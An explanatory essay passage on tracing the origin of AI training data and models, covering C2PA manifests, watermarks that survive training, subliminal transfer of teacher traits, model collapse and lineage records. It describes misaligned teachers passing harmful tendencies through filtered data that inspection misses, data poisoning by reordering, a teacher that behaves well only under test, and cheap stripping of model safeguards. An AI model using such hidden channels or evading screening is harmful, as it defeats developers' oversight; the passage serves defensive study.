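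The description of the operation remains exact. "Fine-tuned from this base model on a set with shares (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)" is true and useful, as long as readers don't mistake the three numbers for a property of the weights.

### How C2PA represents derivation

C2PA's manifests come closest to a working version of the graph rule. Each manifest can list ingredients, and each ingredient has one of three relationships to the new file. The Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes open-source tools for C2PA, defines them as follows:

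- `parentOf`: the new file is a derived version of this ingredient. A manifest can have at most one parent, and its first action must be `opened`.
- `componentOf`: the ingredient is one of the assets that make up the new file. It needs a `placed` action.
- `inputTo`: a computational process, such as an AI model, used the ingredient as input.

In an example from C2PA's implementation guidance, a newspaper's media editor opens a photojournalist's picture, crops it and darkens the edges. The original is the parent, and the manifest lists both edits. Ben's example 901 would have a similar manifest, with the human draft as the parent and the model's change as an edit. If the editor pasted a second picture into the first, the second picture would be a component. Because a file can have only one parent, Ben can't merge two datasets as equal parents. He has to open one and place the other in it,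 or start a new dataset and place both in that.

Long histories make large manifests, so a tool may prune or summarize a branch of the graph. C2PA allows the tool to replace the branch with an ingredient that has one of the source-type values instead of a manifest. An ingredient can't have both, and software that finds both must report a validation failure. After the replacement, a reader can still check that the signer stated the source type, but can no longer check the history behind it.

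Pruning a branch of the graph means choosing one value for everything in it, which amounts to applying a propagation rule. Using the value for a mix with at least one generative element is much like taking the highest label, because it applies even if only one part in twenty is AI-made. Repeated pruning can therefore bring back saturation, where more and more items carry that value, even in a system that began with a complete graph.

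C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recommends storing a dataset's manifest in a separate file, since text and binary datasets have no place to embed one. A top-level manifest can list many files with their hashes, including separate manifests for the training, test and evaluation parts. The guidance extends this to the small batches used in training, because an attacker can corrupt a model by changing how the data is split or even its order during training.

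If Ben keeps his 1,000 examples in one file, a single hash in the manifest will reveal any change to that file. But the manifest won't identify example 734 as AI-generated unless Ben stores that label in the file or gives each example its own entry.

Under the C2PA guidance, a fine-tuned model has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Developers can also record intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Each checkpoint lists the previous checkpoint and the training data as its ingredients, which makes it possible to trace two later releases back to the checkpoint they share.

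C2PA's documents disagree on how to link a model to its training data. The sample manifest in the machine-learning guidance lists a training set as `componentOf`, although the model file contains no copy of it. The 2026 paper on synthetic content uses `inputTo` for references to training data and describes such inputs as context rather than parts of the result. `inputTo` fits training better, but a program that computed labels only from parents and components would skip a training set listed that way and include one listed as `componentOf`.

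Adapters raise a related problem. Ben's adapter has the same two ingredients as a fine-tuned model, but it can't run without the base model. The guidance offers two ways to show where an answer came from:

```
As a fine-tuned model:
  answer <- adapter <- base model
                    <- example set

As an ensemble (two models working together):
  answer <- base model
         <- adapter <- base model
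                    <- example set
```

The fine-tuned version is shorter, but the reader has to know that an adapter needs its base model. The ensemble version makes this explicit and lists the base model twice. In semiring notation, the two versions are base·set and base²·set. Both give the same result when trust is scored as 0 or 1, because squaring either number leaves it unchanged. But a rule that adds up shares would count the base model twice in the ensemble version. C2PA has not yet published guidance on ensembles, so developers who use that version have to work out the details themselves.

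### Watermarks that leave a trace in the weights

All of these records depend on someone keeping them. A watermark in the training text can leave evidence in a model even if its developer kept no record, because the model learns some of the watermark's pattern.

In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed account of how a watermark in training text affects the language model trained on it. They borrowed the word "radioactive" from earlier work on images. In their main experiment, a secret key and the two preceding tokens determined a "green" quarter of the vocabulary at each step, and the generating model favoured green tokens. Someone with the key can recompute the green lists and count the green tokens in a model's output. A model not trained on marked text should choose green tokens about 25% of the time, and one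 trained on it should choose them slightly more often.

A tester who scores enough tokens can detect even a tiny excess of green ones. Among 225,000 tokens, about 56,250 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of about 205. A count of 57,150, or 25.4%, is more than four standard deviations above that. The probability of a count at least that high by chance (the p-value) is below 10⁻⁵.

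The researchers had one Llama model generate 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, and fine-tuned an older Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs. How much marked text they needed to reach a p-value below 10⁻⁵ depended on what the tester had:

| The tester has | Marked share of the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|
| The marked text that the developer may have used | 1% is enough |
| The model's weights, but not that text | 5% is enough |
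| Only the model's answers | about 10% |

The test can give false positives because the tester's prompts contain marked text, and a model can copy green tokens from a prompt without having been trained on marked data. When Sander and colleagues counted each distinct sequence only once but kept those that the prompt could have supplied, models never trained on marked data got average p-values below 10⁻³⁰ in the answers-only test. When they also excluded those sequences, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such models.

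*How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes another source of false alarms. If the marking method does not act on each token separately, the marked text can contain too many places where the natural next word happens to be green. A model that was not trained on the marked text but has similar language patterns will then also produce green words too often.

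Later studies found that many kinds of mark survive training. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) had a teacher model write worked solutions to mathematics problems, called reasoning traces, under three different watermarks. All three passed to smaller student models trained on the traces. The students scored between 75% and 80% on a standard set of school mathematics problems, much like a student trained on unmarked traces. The test for one of the watermarks gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁰, but it used both the student's weights and the exact training traces, which a company investigating a competitor will rarely have.

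A mark can be carried by a model's habits of interaction as well as its choice of words. In *Asking Back*, Mehrabi and Hosseinmardi (2026) gave a teacher model distinctive habits of interaction and trained 63 student models on its output. The habits carried over at between 45% and 89% relative fidelity, depending on the student's model family. *BitMark* (2025) reports a similar effect for images. After a second model of the same architecture was trained on marked pictures, a test flagged 99.7% of its output at a 1% false-alarm rate.

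A mark can also pass through annotations. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the student model received no text from the teacher, only numerical scores for its own answers, but it still picked up a detectable mark in the form of its answers and in how it solved problems. If Ben recorded lineage for the text in his training set but not for the scores, he would miss this route.

People can mark their own writing too. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, added passages about an invented entity to training data, and models memorised the false facts. The data's owner could then check whether a suspect model was trained on it by asking about those facts, which appear nowhere else. A trace in the weights is therefore evidence of a particular source, which may not be an AI system.

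#### When the tester sees only the answers

The most useful test for an outsider would need only a model's answers. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, built one that doesn't count favoured tokens. The tester collects the suspect model's answers to a set of mathematics questions, and has the teacher answer other questions under the real key and 999 decoy keys. For each collection, the tester calculates how a small third model's weights would have to change to make those answers more likely. After removing the directions of change that unmarked models have in common, the tester ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their direction matches the suspect's. The p-value is

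p = (1 + number of decoys that match at least as well as the real key) / 1,000.

If the real key ranks first, the p-value is 0.001. The evaluation used 1,200 student models for each of several watermark settings, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. When the watermark's pattern depended on one preceding token, the new test detected 79% of the student models and the 2024 test detected 29%. When it depended on three, the new test detected 45% and the 2024 test detected 1.3%.

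The results behind these averages varied widely. In further experiments with the three-token watermark and a 1% false-alarm rate, Chang and colleagues found that the test did no better than chance when at most 10% of the traces were marked, and caught over 90% of students when at least 75% were. The 2024 result for answers alone, in which 10% was enough, came from a much larger training set and a watermark that influenced word choice more strongly, so neither figure is a general threshold. Detection also rose with the size of the adapter, from 16% at rank 16, the smallest in the comparison, to 100% at rank 512. Ben has only 300 AI-generated examples, against 1,900 traces in these experiments, and the rank-8 adapter in the earlier example is smaller than any in the comparison, so a test of his model's answers could easily find nothing.

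Further training weakens the trace, but how much depends on whether the tester uses the model's weights or only its answers. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) found that models which had learned to produce a watermark lost the ability after fine-tuning on normal text. In the 2024 experiments, a second round of fine-tuning on human text raised the average p-value from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸ in a test that used the model's weights. Chang and colleagues trained the students further on general reasoning text. With the easiest watermark setting, their answers-only test then detected 1% of the students at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is no better than chance. A test with the weights and the original traces still detected 82%. The students remained detectable from their answers after reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for correct answers, and after their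 weights were stored at lower precision.

A negative test result is weak evidence that a model is clean, partly because the result depends on the subject of the questions. Student models that had learned from marked mathematics traces looked almost clean when the test used questions about code or ordinary chat.

A positive result is stronger evidence, but only that the model was trained on text with that key. It doesn't identify the examples or their share of the data, and it can't show whether the developer collected the text on purpose or found it on the web.

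More training text will have such marks. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text and that other providers would use their own marks. Each provider has a separate key, so a tester needs the key for each mark. Anthropic also warns that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and that light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words to detect. If Ben's 300 AI-generated and 100 AI-edited examples all came from such a model, any trace they left in his chat model could not be used to tell the two groups apart.

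## What origin reveals that the content does not

The watermarks in the previous section pass from one model to another because somebody put them in the text on purpose. Other properties of a model can pass to its students by accident, including some that no developer would choose to copy. The main safety argument for origin labels starts from this fact and has three premises:

1. Data that a model generates or edits can carry that model's traits into another model that trains on it.
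2. People and programs that inspect the data can miss those traits.
3. A record that names the generating model lets a developer test that model or leave its data out.

If all three are true, a label can give safety information that the data does not. Experiments support the first two fairly well in narrow settings, but the evidence for the third has more gaps.

### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

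Most of the evidence concerns subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from unrelated data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) prompted a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in a strict format, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on them, and asked this student about its favourite animal. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students in such experiments named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

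The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to math problems, and it extends beyond harmless preferences. Some teachers were misaligned, meaning they generally tended to give harmful answers. Students trained on these teachers' numbers began to give harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The teacher and student had to share a base model. Training on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the version Nature published in April 2026, widens the condition slightly to "same (or behaviourally matched) base models".

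Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain this condition. The reasoning is short if the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. Suppose both models start from the same weights, and a little training moves the teacher's weights by t. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the weights into the resulting change in the outputs. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jt. One small step of training moves the student's weights by

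s = η Jᵀ(Jt),

where η is the step size. The overlap between the two movements is

s · t = η ‖Jt‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and it moves toward the teacher whenever their outputs differ, whether the input is a question about owls or a list of numbers. The same J applies to both models only because they started from the same weights. The theorem covers a single small step, while real training takes many steps on sampled text, so the theorem makes the effect plausible but doesn't predict its size.

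Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, put "You love cats" in the teacher's system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before the conversation starts. They found that this shifts the teacher's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) in a roughly constant direction, and that training on the teacher's number lists shifts the student's activations in almost the same direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student learned almost none of the preference for cats.

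This account also explains why some traits don't pass on. For four of 16 animals, adding the direction to an untrained model didn't change its preferences, and students didn't pick up a preference for those animals either. The account fits the shared-base condition too. Different models represent "cat" by different directions, so a pattern that the direction leaves in one model's numbers usually won't have the same effect on another model.

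### Inspecting the data

Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the traits in the data before training. They asked language models to classify the examples, put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods worked reliably. Balcells Obeso and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed more generally that data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model trained on it.

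Inspection can do better if it uses the base model itself. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, prepared four innocuous-looking datasets meant to make a model favour pandas, New York City, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. A keyword search and a check by GPT-4o flagged nothing in any of them. The researchers then ran each dataset through the untrained model, averaged the resulting activations and added the average to the model's activations while it answered questions about its favourites. These were the results for one 14-billion-weight model:

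| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the right direction for three of the four, although it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan. The model's preference for New York fell sharply, as it did after training on ordinary data. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because Wang and colleagues tried several strengths for the added average, reported the best result, and knew which preferences to ask about.

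The second premise therefore needs a small correction. Although a person or another model reading the data can easily miss a trait, someone who already suspects what the trait is may catch it by running the data through the right base model.

### When a model only rewords the text

Number lists are unusual training data, and a model wrote all of them. For Ben's 100 AI-edited examples, the question is instead whether a model can pass on a trait by editing text whose content came from somebody else.

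In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested this with paraphrases. They gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt expressing love for an animal and told it to reword 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work, without changing their meaning. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness from 0 to 1. The researchers kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.95 and contained no words connected with the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these and compared it with a control model fine-tuned on paraphrases from a teacher with no system prompt.

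For dolphins and eagles, they repeated the experiment with sentences that insulted the animal, including one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The table shows how many percentage points more often the student chose the animal than the control did:

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
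| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

A student model could develop a stronger preference for dolphins by training on insults to dolphins, as long as a model that preferred dolphins had reworded them. Control students trained on neutral rewordings of the same insults, and their preferences barely changed, so frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the result.

The study is narrow. Only two of the five preferences passed strongly, the researchers tested one small model, and no people checked whether the paraphrases were faithful. Claude wrote the original sentences, so the paraphrases were, strictly speaking, one model's text edited by another. That shouldn't affect the comparison much, because both teachers worked from the same sentences.

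If the result holds for other traits, it counts against rules that exempt meaning-preserving edits from labeling, as the EU's exception for standard editing does. Such rules are reasonable when the label is meant to tell readers whether content is authentic, but for training data they could leave the kind of text used in this experiment unlabeled.

Paraphrasing suspect data may not clean it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that paraphrased data from a biased teacher model still passed on the bias in many configurations. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, by Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, reports that rewording the prompts or mixing data from several teachers mostly suppressed the effect. An origin label should therefore stay with an example after paraphrasing, and it helps to know whether a dataset's AI text came from one model or many.

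### Is it an artifact of adapter training?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect depends on how researchers train the student. Researchers experimenting on openly available models usually train only a LoRA adapter. When Nief and colleagues varied the adapter's rank, a preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. Transfer was weaker at much lower or higher ranks, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

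In one study, the student models' preferences depended heavily on the system prompt. One student model trained with Qwen's default system prompt chose wolves in about 50% of its answers under that prompt, but in about 13% without a system prompt.

Other results on full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, are mixed. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in any of three models. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found transfer when they biased the teacher by adding a trained direction to its activations instead of using a prompt. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) repeated their setting for owls, cats and dogs, with one run each. The students acquired all three preferences, though those for owls and cats were weaker than with adapters. With a prompted teacher and a similar amount of data, there was barely any transfer.

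The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns each gradient into a change of weights, may also matter. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found no transfer under full fine-tuning with AdamW, a standard optimizer, at any of eight learning rates, but plain gradient descent did produce some. The paper also cites a study in which full fine-tuning had no effect with 10,000 examples but did with far more.

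Calling the effect an "artifact" is therefore too strong, because it can occur without adapters, and adapters don't appear in the theorem. But the objection narrows the first premise, because a developer who trains all the weights on about 10,000 examples from a prompted teacher will probably see little or no transfer. Ben has only 300 AI-generated examples, so his risk from this route may be small even if he trains an adapter.

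Many developers, though, normally fine-tune with adapters. Some of the strongest original results came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose its method, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether adapters explain those results. The dependence on a shared system prompt also offers limited reassurance, since a developer may well train and release a model with the same default prompt.

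### Transfer between model families

If traits passed only between models with the same base, a developer could avoid the problem by using a teacher from another family. Recent evidence partly supports this. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a Qwen model to count letters with 97.6% accuracy. A second copy of the original Qwen model also improved after training on the first one's answers to unrelated instructions, though it stayed far less accurate than its teacher. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, about the same as before training (9.8%) and as a control student (9.3%).

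In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025) got a different result with open-ended text. They had Google's Gemma 3 answer ordinary questions concisely while putting a love of Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Stalin or Reagan into the answers. They removed answers that mentioned the subject, then discarded any that another model flagged for remaining positive sentiment. Student models from the Qwen and OLMo families trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preferences. Some came to prefer a closely related subject instead, and those trained on the pro-Stalin data often preferred Lenin.

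Draganov and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't strictly subliminal, because the text still had faint associations with its subject. The New York data contained repeated recommendations of public transport, and the Stalin data was full of the phrase "forging ahead". One commenter wanted to call this "subtle generalization" and keep "subliminal" for the effect that doesn't cross between models.

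The distinction matters for labels. A signal that works in any model is probably related to the text's meaning, so a careful reader might find it. A commenter on the post reported that Claude Opus 4.5 could identify some of the hidden subjects after seeing 1,000 samples and a description of the method, though it missed Catholicism and Reagan. With a less informative prompt, it got one of three right. If a signal works only in a related model, it may mean nothing to any reader, and the name of the teacher's base model is then especially useful.

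A model's checkpoint can also be hard to identify. The names GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o don't show whether the two share a checkpoint, so an outside developer might treat them as different models.

Labels on individual items can miss a trait if a model selected the data but did not write it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scores existing examples by how well they agree with a prompted model, then keeps the best matches. People could have written every example, so each could be correctly labeled "human-made", but the set as a whole could still pass on a bias. A provenance record would need to include the selection step and the model that did it. Clarke and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that the mixture can matter more than any single item in it.

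### What a developer can do with the name

Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking provenance and testing the generating model may still work where content filters fail. The Nature paper's abstract similarly recommends that safety evaluations cover where models and training data came from.

The name of the model that generated a dataset isn't enough to establish its origin. In the paraphrase study, GPT-4.1 nano wrote both the data that passed on a preference for dolphins and the control data that didn't. The teachers differed only in their system prompts. A developer whose record says only "GPT-4.1 nano" can't tell which kind of data they have. They need the exact version of the weights and the full prompt, and may not have either if they bought the data or used a service that adds its own hidden instructions.

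Even if he has both and can run the teacher himself, he still has to decide what to test for. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers one of 30 preferences and measured how the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers changed. In 75.3% of 900 evaluations, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could make its student favour green more than emerald, relative to where each had started. Someone who tested Ben's model only for the trait they had found in the teacher could miss the main effect. Cloud and colleagues point out that a teacher that behaves well only during tests would be even harder to check.

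Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, have a method that doesn't require knowing the trait. They take several datasets from one teacher and fine-tune the same base model separately on each. A trait of the teacher should change the weights in much the same way every time, while a skill such as coding should vary with the dataset. They average the weight changes to get Δ̄, calculate the matrix S of variances and covariances across the datasets, and compute

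S⁻¹Δ̄.

In the simplest case, this divides the average change in each direction by the variance of the change in that direction. Suppose the change has an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 in the direction of a trait, and an average of 5 and a variance of 4 in the direction of a skill. The average change points mostly toward the skill, but after the division the trait scores 100 and the skill scores 1.25.

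Egan and colleagues tried this on ten kinds of data, including code, news summaries and lists of minerals. They estimated the direction from nine adapters and removed it from the tenth, which eliminated the animal preference without harming the model's performance on its task. When they instead pushed the model a long way along the direction, it began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, revealing the trait even to someone who didn't know what to look for.

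The experiments used one model and rank-8 adapters, with the same system prompt for every dataset from a given teacher, so harder cases remain untested. The method also depends on knowing which datasets came from the same teacher. An origin record is the natural source of that information, and here even an anonymous identifier for the teacher would be enough.

A developer may be able to find some traits without any record. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the hidden preference of nearly every student model they examined, using only that model's weights. If such methods work for more serious traits, they will weaken the case for using labels to detect problems. But they could be used only after training, and the developer would still need a record to find the data responsible.

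A teacher model's name is also useful when nobody can test the teacher. Ben can choose to train only an unrelated base model on the teacher's data, or he can leave the data out, either from the start or after somebody finds a fault in the teacher. The third premise is more secure for these uses of the name than for testing the teacher in advance.

### Model collapse

The older argument for separating human from AI text concerns quality. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first. The output then became increasingly nonsensical, and by the ninth generation a passage about medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits.

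If one sentence in 10,000 mentions a particular fact, a random sample of 10,000 sentences will miss it about 37% of the time. A model trained only on a sample that misses the fact can't learn it, and neither can a model trained only on the first model's output. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers must keep access to original human data, which raises the question of how to tell it apart from AI text.

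Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that people don't usually throw away the old data when they generate more. They compared the two situations in linear regression, where a learner estimates d coefficients from T noisy data points. With noise variance σ² and standard random inputs, the first model's expected error is

E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

Each later model trains on data that the previous one generated, with fresh noise. If every new batch replaces the last, each adds the same amount of error, and after n generations the total is nE₁. If the batches accumulate, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data. Its noise has a weight of 1/n and adds 1/n² to the error, so

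Eₙ = E₁(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < (π²/6)E₁ ≈ 1.64E₁.

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times the original in the first case and about 1.6 times in the second. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw a similar contrast in models of language, images and molecules.

This result weakens the argument for labels, because the learner pools all the data without knowing which of it is real. The bound requires only that someone keep the original data. Labels would still help somewhat in the regression example, where a learner who could pick out the first batch would keep its error at E₁, up to 39% lower than with the mixed pool. That figure assumes that generated data contains no new information, but developers often check and select a model's output before training on it.

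A bounded error can still be harmful. Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) showed in *Strong Model Collapse* that, in regression with a fixed share of synthetic data, even 1% can stop a larger training set from improving the result. If that carries over to language models, keeping the human data is not enough, and developers need to separate out poor synthetic data or give it less weight.

Later experiments suggest that separating AI text from human text can help, but removing all AI text would be a mistake. In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) used a detector to favour probably human text when choosing training data, which prevented the decline in small language models. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared different kinds of synthetic text in a single round of training. With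 large amounts of data, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training with rephrased text showed no sign of collapse, while training on mixtures that included model-generated textbook-style text showed some of the patterns the theory predicts.

A filter that sorted text only into "human" and "AI" would have discarded the rephrased pages along with the generated textbooks. A label that separates AI-edited from AI-generated text would help a developer judge quality better. But the paraphrase study gives no reason to think AI-edited text is safer with respect to hidden traits, so the developer also needs to know which model did the editing.

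## Recording how one model was made from another

Hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base, so a developer needs to know which model a teacher model came from as well as the teacher's name. Most developers don't train a large model from scratch but take an existing one, the parent, and change it through fine-tuning, an adapter, merging, quantization, pruning, distillation or direct editing of a stored fact.

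### What to record about each operation

A record of any of these operations needs the operation's name and hashes of the parent's weights and the resulting weights. The other details depend on the operation.

For ordinary fine-tuning, the record described earlier for Ben's chat model is enough. Reinforcement learning is harder to document because the model learns from rewards for its own attempts, so there is no fixed set of good answers to hash. The record must include the tasks, the reward rules and the time of any change to those rules. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the research team at Cursor, the company behind Agent Trace, describes an example. During training, the team's coding model started leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. The team watched for such habits and occasionally added rewards partway through, so a record of only the final reward rules would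 be incomplete.

An adapter works properly only with the weights it was trained on. If the base model's publisher uploads new weights under the old name, the adapter may still run but give worse answers. *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a set of course notes, therefore asks for the exact base model and revision. It also asks for the chat template, which fixes how the software formats a conversation for the model. If a publisher permanently merges the adapter into the base weights and releases one file, the notes ask for the base model's licence terms and the merging procedure.

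Merging combines the weights of two or more models, usually without further training. Suppose Ana and Ben each fine-tune the same base W₀, which gives A = W₀ + a and B = W₀ + b. A merge with shares of 0.7 and 0.3 is

M = 0.7A + 0.3B = W₀ + 0.7a + 0.3b.

The record should list both parent models, the method used to combine them and the share of each. Anyone with the two parent files can then repeat the calculation and check the result.

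Quantization stores weights at lower precision to save memory. In a simple version with step size s, each weight w becomes s · round(w/s). If s is 0.05, then 0.137 and 0.161 both become 0.15, and nobody can recover the originals from the new file. The record needs to include the method, the number of bits per weight and any sample text used to set the step sizes.

Pruning removes weights or whole layers that seem to contribute little. The record should include the rule for choosing what to remove and the share removed. Developers often train a pruned model further to recover lost performance, and that training needs its own entry.

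For distillation, the record needs the teacher's exact version, its full system prompt, the questions it was asked and the student's starting weights. A student that starts from a base model has two sources, the base and the teacher.

Direct editing changes one fact in a model without an ordinary training run. Suppose a matrix W in one layer turns a vector k, which represents a company, into Wk, from which later layers work out the name of its former director. To make the layer output a vector v for the new director instead, an editor can use

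W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying both sides by k gives W′k = v, while any vector at right angles to k gives the same output as before. The outputs for vectors that partly overlap with k also change, so editing a fact about one company can disturb facts about similar companies. The record should include the old and new facts, the layer, any tests for side effects, and the vectors k and v − Wk. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, these two vectors contain only 8,192 numbers in total, and anyone who has them can undo the edit, apart from rounding errors.

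### The same model or a new one?

In PROV, a changed set of weights is a new entity, however small the change. People who use models are less strict:

| Operation | Can someone recover the parent? | What people usually call the result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Not from the result alone | A new model with a parent |
| Adapter | Yes, by removing it | The base model with an add-on |
| Merging | Only with the other parents and the shares | A new model with several parents |
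| Quantization | No | The same model in a smaller format |
| Pruning | No | A smaller version, or a new model after much retraining |
| Distillation | No | A new model |
| Editing a fact | Yes, with the two vectors | The same model, revised |

Quantization changes nearly every weight and can't be undone, yet most people regard the result as the same model because it behaves almost identically. Fine-tuning may alter behaviour a great deal even if it changes each weight only slightly. According to a joint report on Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model with downloadable weights. Someone who treated the stripped version as an edited copy of the same model might rely on safety tests that no longer apply.

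Whether a modified copy counts as a new model depends on why someone is asking. A quantized copy, for example, may fall under its parent's licence but still need its own accuracy tests. The safest approach is to give each resulting model its own identifier, link it to its parents and record the operation that produced it. A lawyer and a safety tester can then reach different conclusions from the same entry.

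### Cisco's definition of a provenance link

The networking company Cisco published a Model Provenance Constitution in 2026 to settle a narrower question: when does one model count as derived from another? It lists five conditions, and any one of them is enough:

- training that starts from another model's trained weights
- distillation from a teacher
- a mechanical change such as quantization, pruning, merging or a new file format
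- an exact copy
- any chain of these steps.

Under this definition, a similar design, shared training data or a shared vocabulary doesn't link two models. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, for example, come from the same family but aren't linked, because neither model's weights came from the other's. Cisco's reason is that if a similar design were enough, a licence or a security warning for one model could spread to every model built in the same way.

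One of Cisco's exclusions, which treats separate training runs with the same random seed as independent, fits badly with the evidence on hidden traits. With the same code and design, such runs can start from identical random weights, which is the condition in Cloud and colleagues' theorem. Two models can therefore count as independent for licensing and still be a poor choice as teacher and student.

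#### Distillation

Cisco bases its definition on weights but also counts distillation, which need not copy any. This raises the question of how much training on another model's output counts. If Ben's use of 300 AI-generated examples is distillation, his chat model descends from the language model that wrote them as well as from its base. Base models trained on recent web text would then descend from any models that wrote part of it. Because descent through intermediate models also counts, nearly every recent model would be related to nearly every leading chatbot, much as nearly every model gets the same label under the highest-label rule.

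A narrower rule could count only deliberate distillation, but nobody can determine the developer's intentions from the weights. Cisco acknowledges that synthetic data makes it harder to distinguish passing on knowledge from original training, and lists this issue among the questions for later revisions.

If a company secretly distills a competitor's model by training its own model on the competitor's answers, the two models are linked under the definition. But Cisco accepts only three kinds of evidence for a link: documentation from the publisher, verification of the weight files, and authoritative outside analysis. It labels unclear cases "independent" by default. Cisco's tool for comparing weights misclassified 4 of 111 test pairs, including one with a model distilled from 12 layers to 4. A secretly distilled model with a different design from the original would probably be labeled "independent"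 even though it meets the definition of a linked model.

Cisco defends this default by arguing that a false link can lead to an unfair accusation, while manual reviews and licence audits can catch a missed link. That is reasonable in a licence dispute. For a developer looking for inherited faults, a missed link is the greater risk, and a separate "unknown" label would be more useful.

#### A merge of two parents

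Ana and Ben's merged model, M, is an easier case. Cisco counts merging as a mechanical change, so M is linked to both A and B. The link is the same whether B's share is 30% or 0.3%, which makes sense for a licence but makes the link a poor indicator of how much M resembles either parent.

The direction of each link in a lineage graph matters. Suppose someone builds a model by stacking layers from two models that different companies trained from scratch. Both companies' models are parents of the new one. A program that followed links in either direction would label the two original models as related, merely because someone else had combined them. Links that run only from child to parent prevent this mistake.

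### Fields for naming a parent

Hugging Face runs the Hub, a site that hosts more than two million models. A publisher describes a model there in a model card, a text file with a block of structured fields at the top. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* explains two fields for derivation. Ben's card could include:

```
base_model: example-lab/base-7b
base_model_relation: finetune
datasets:
- ben/qa-1000
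```

The relation can be `finetune`, `adapter`, `quantized` or `merge`. If Ben leaves it out, the Hub infers one. For a merge, he would list two or more base models.

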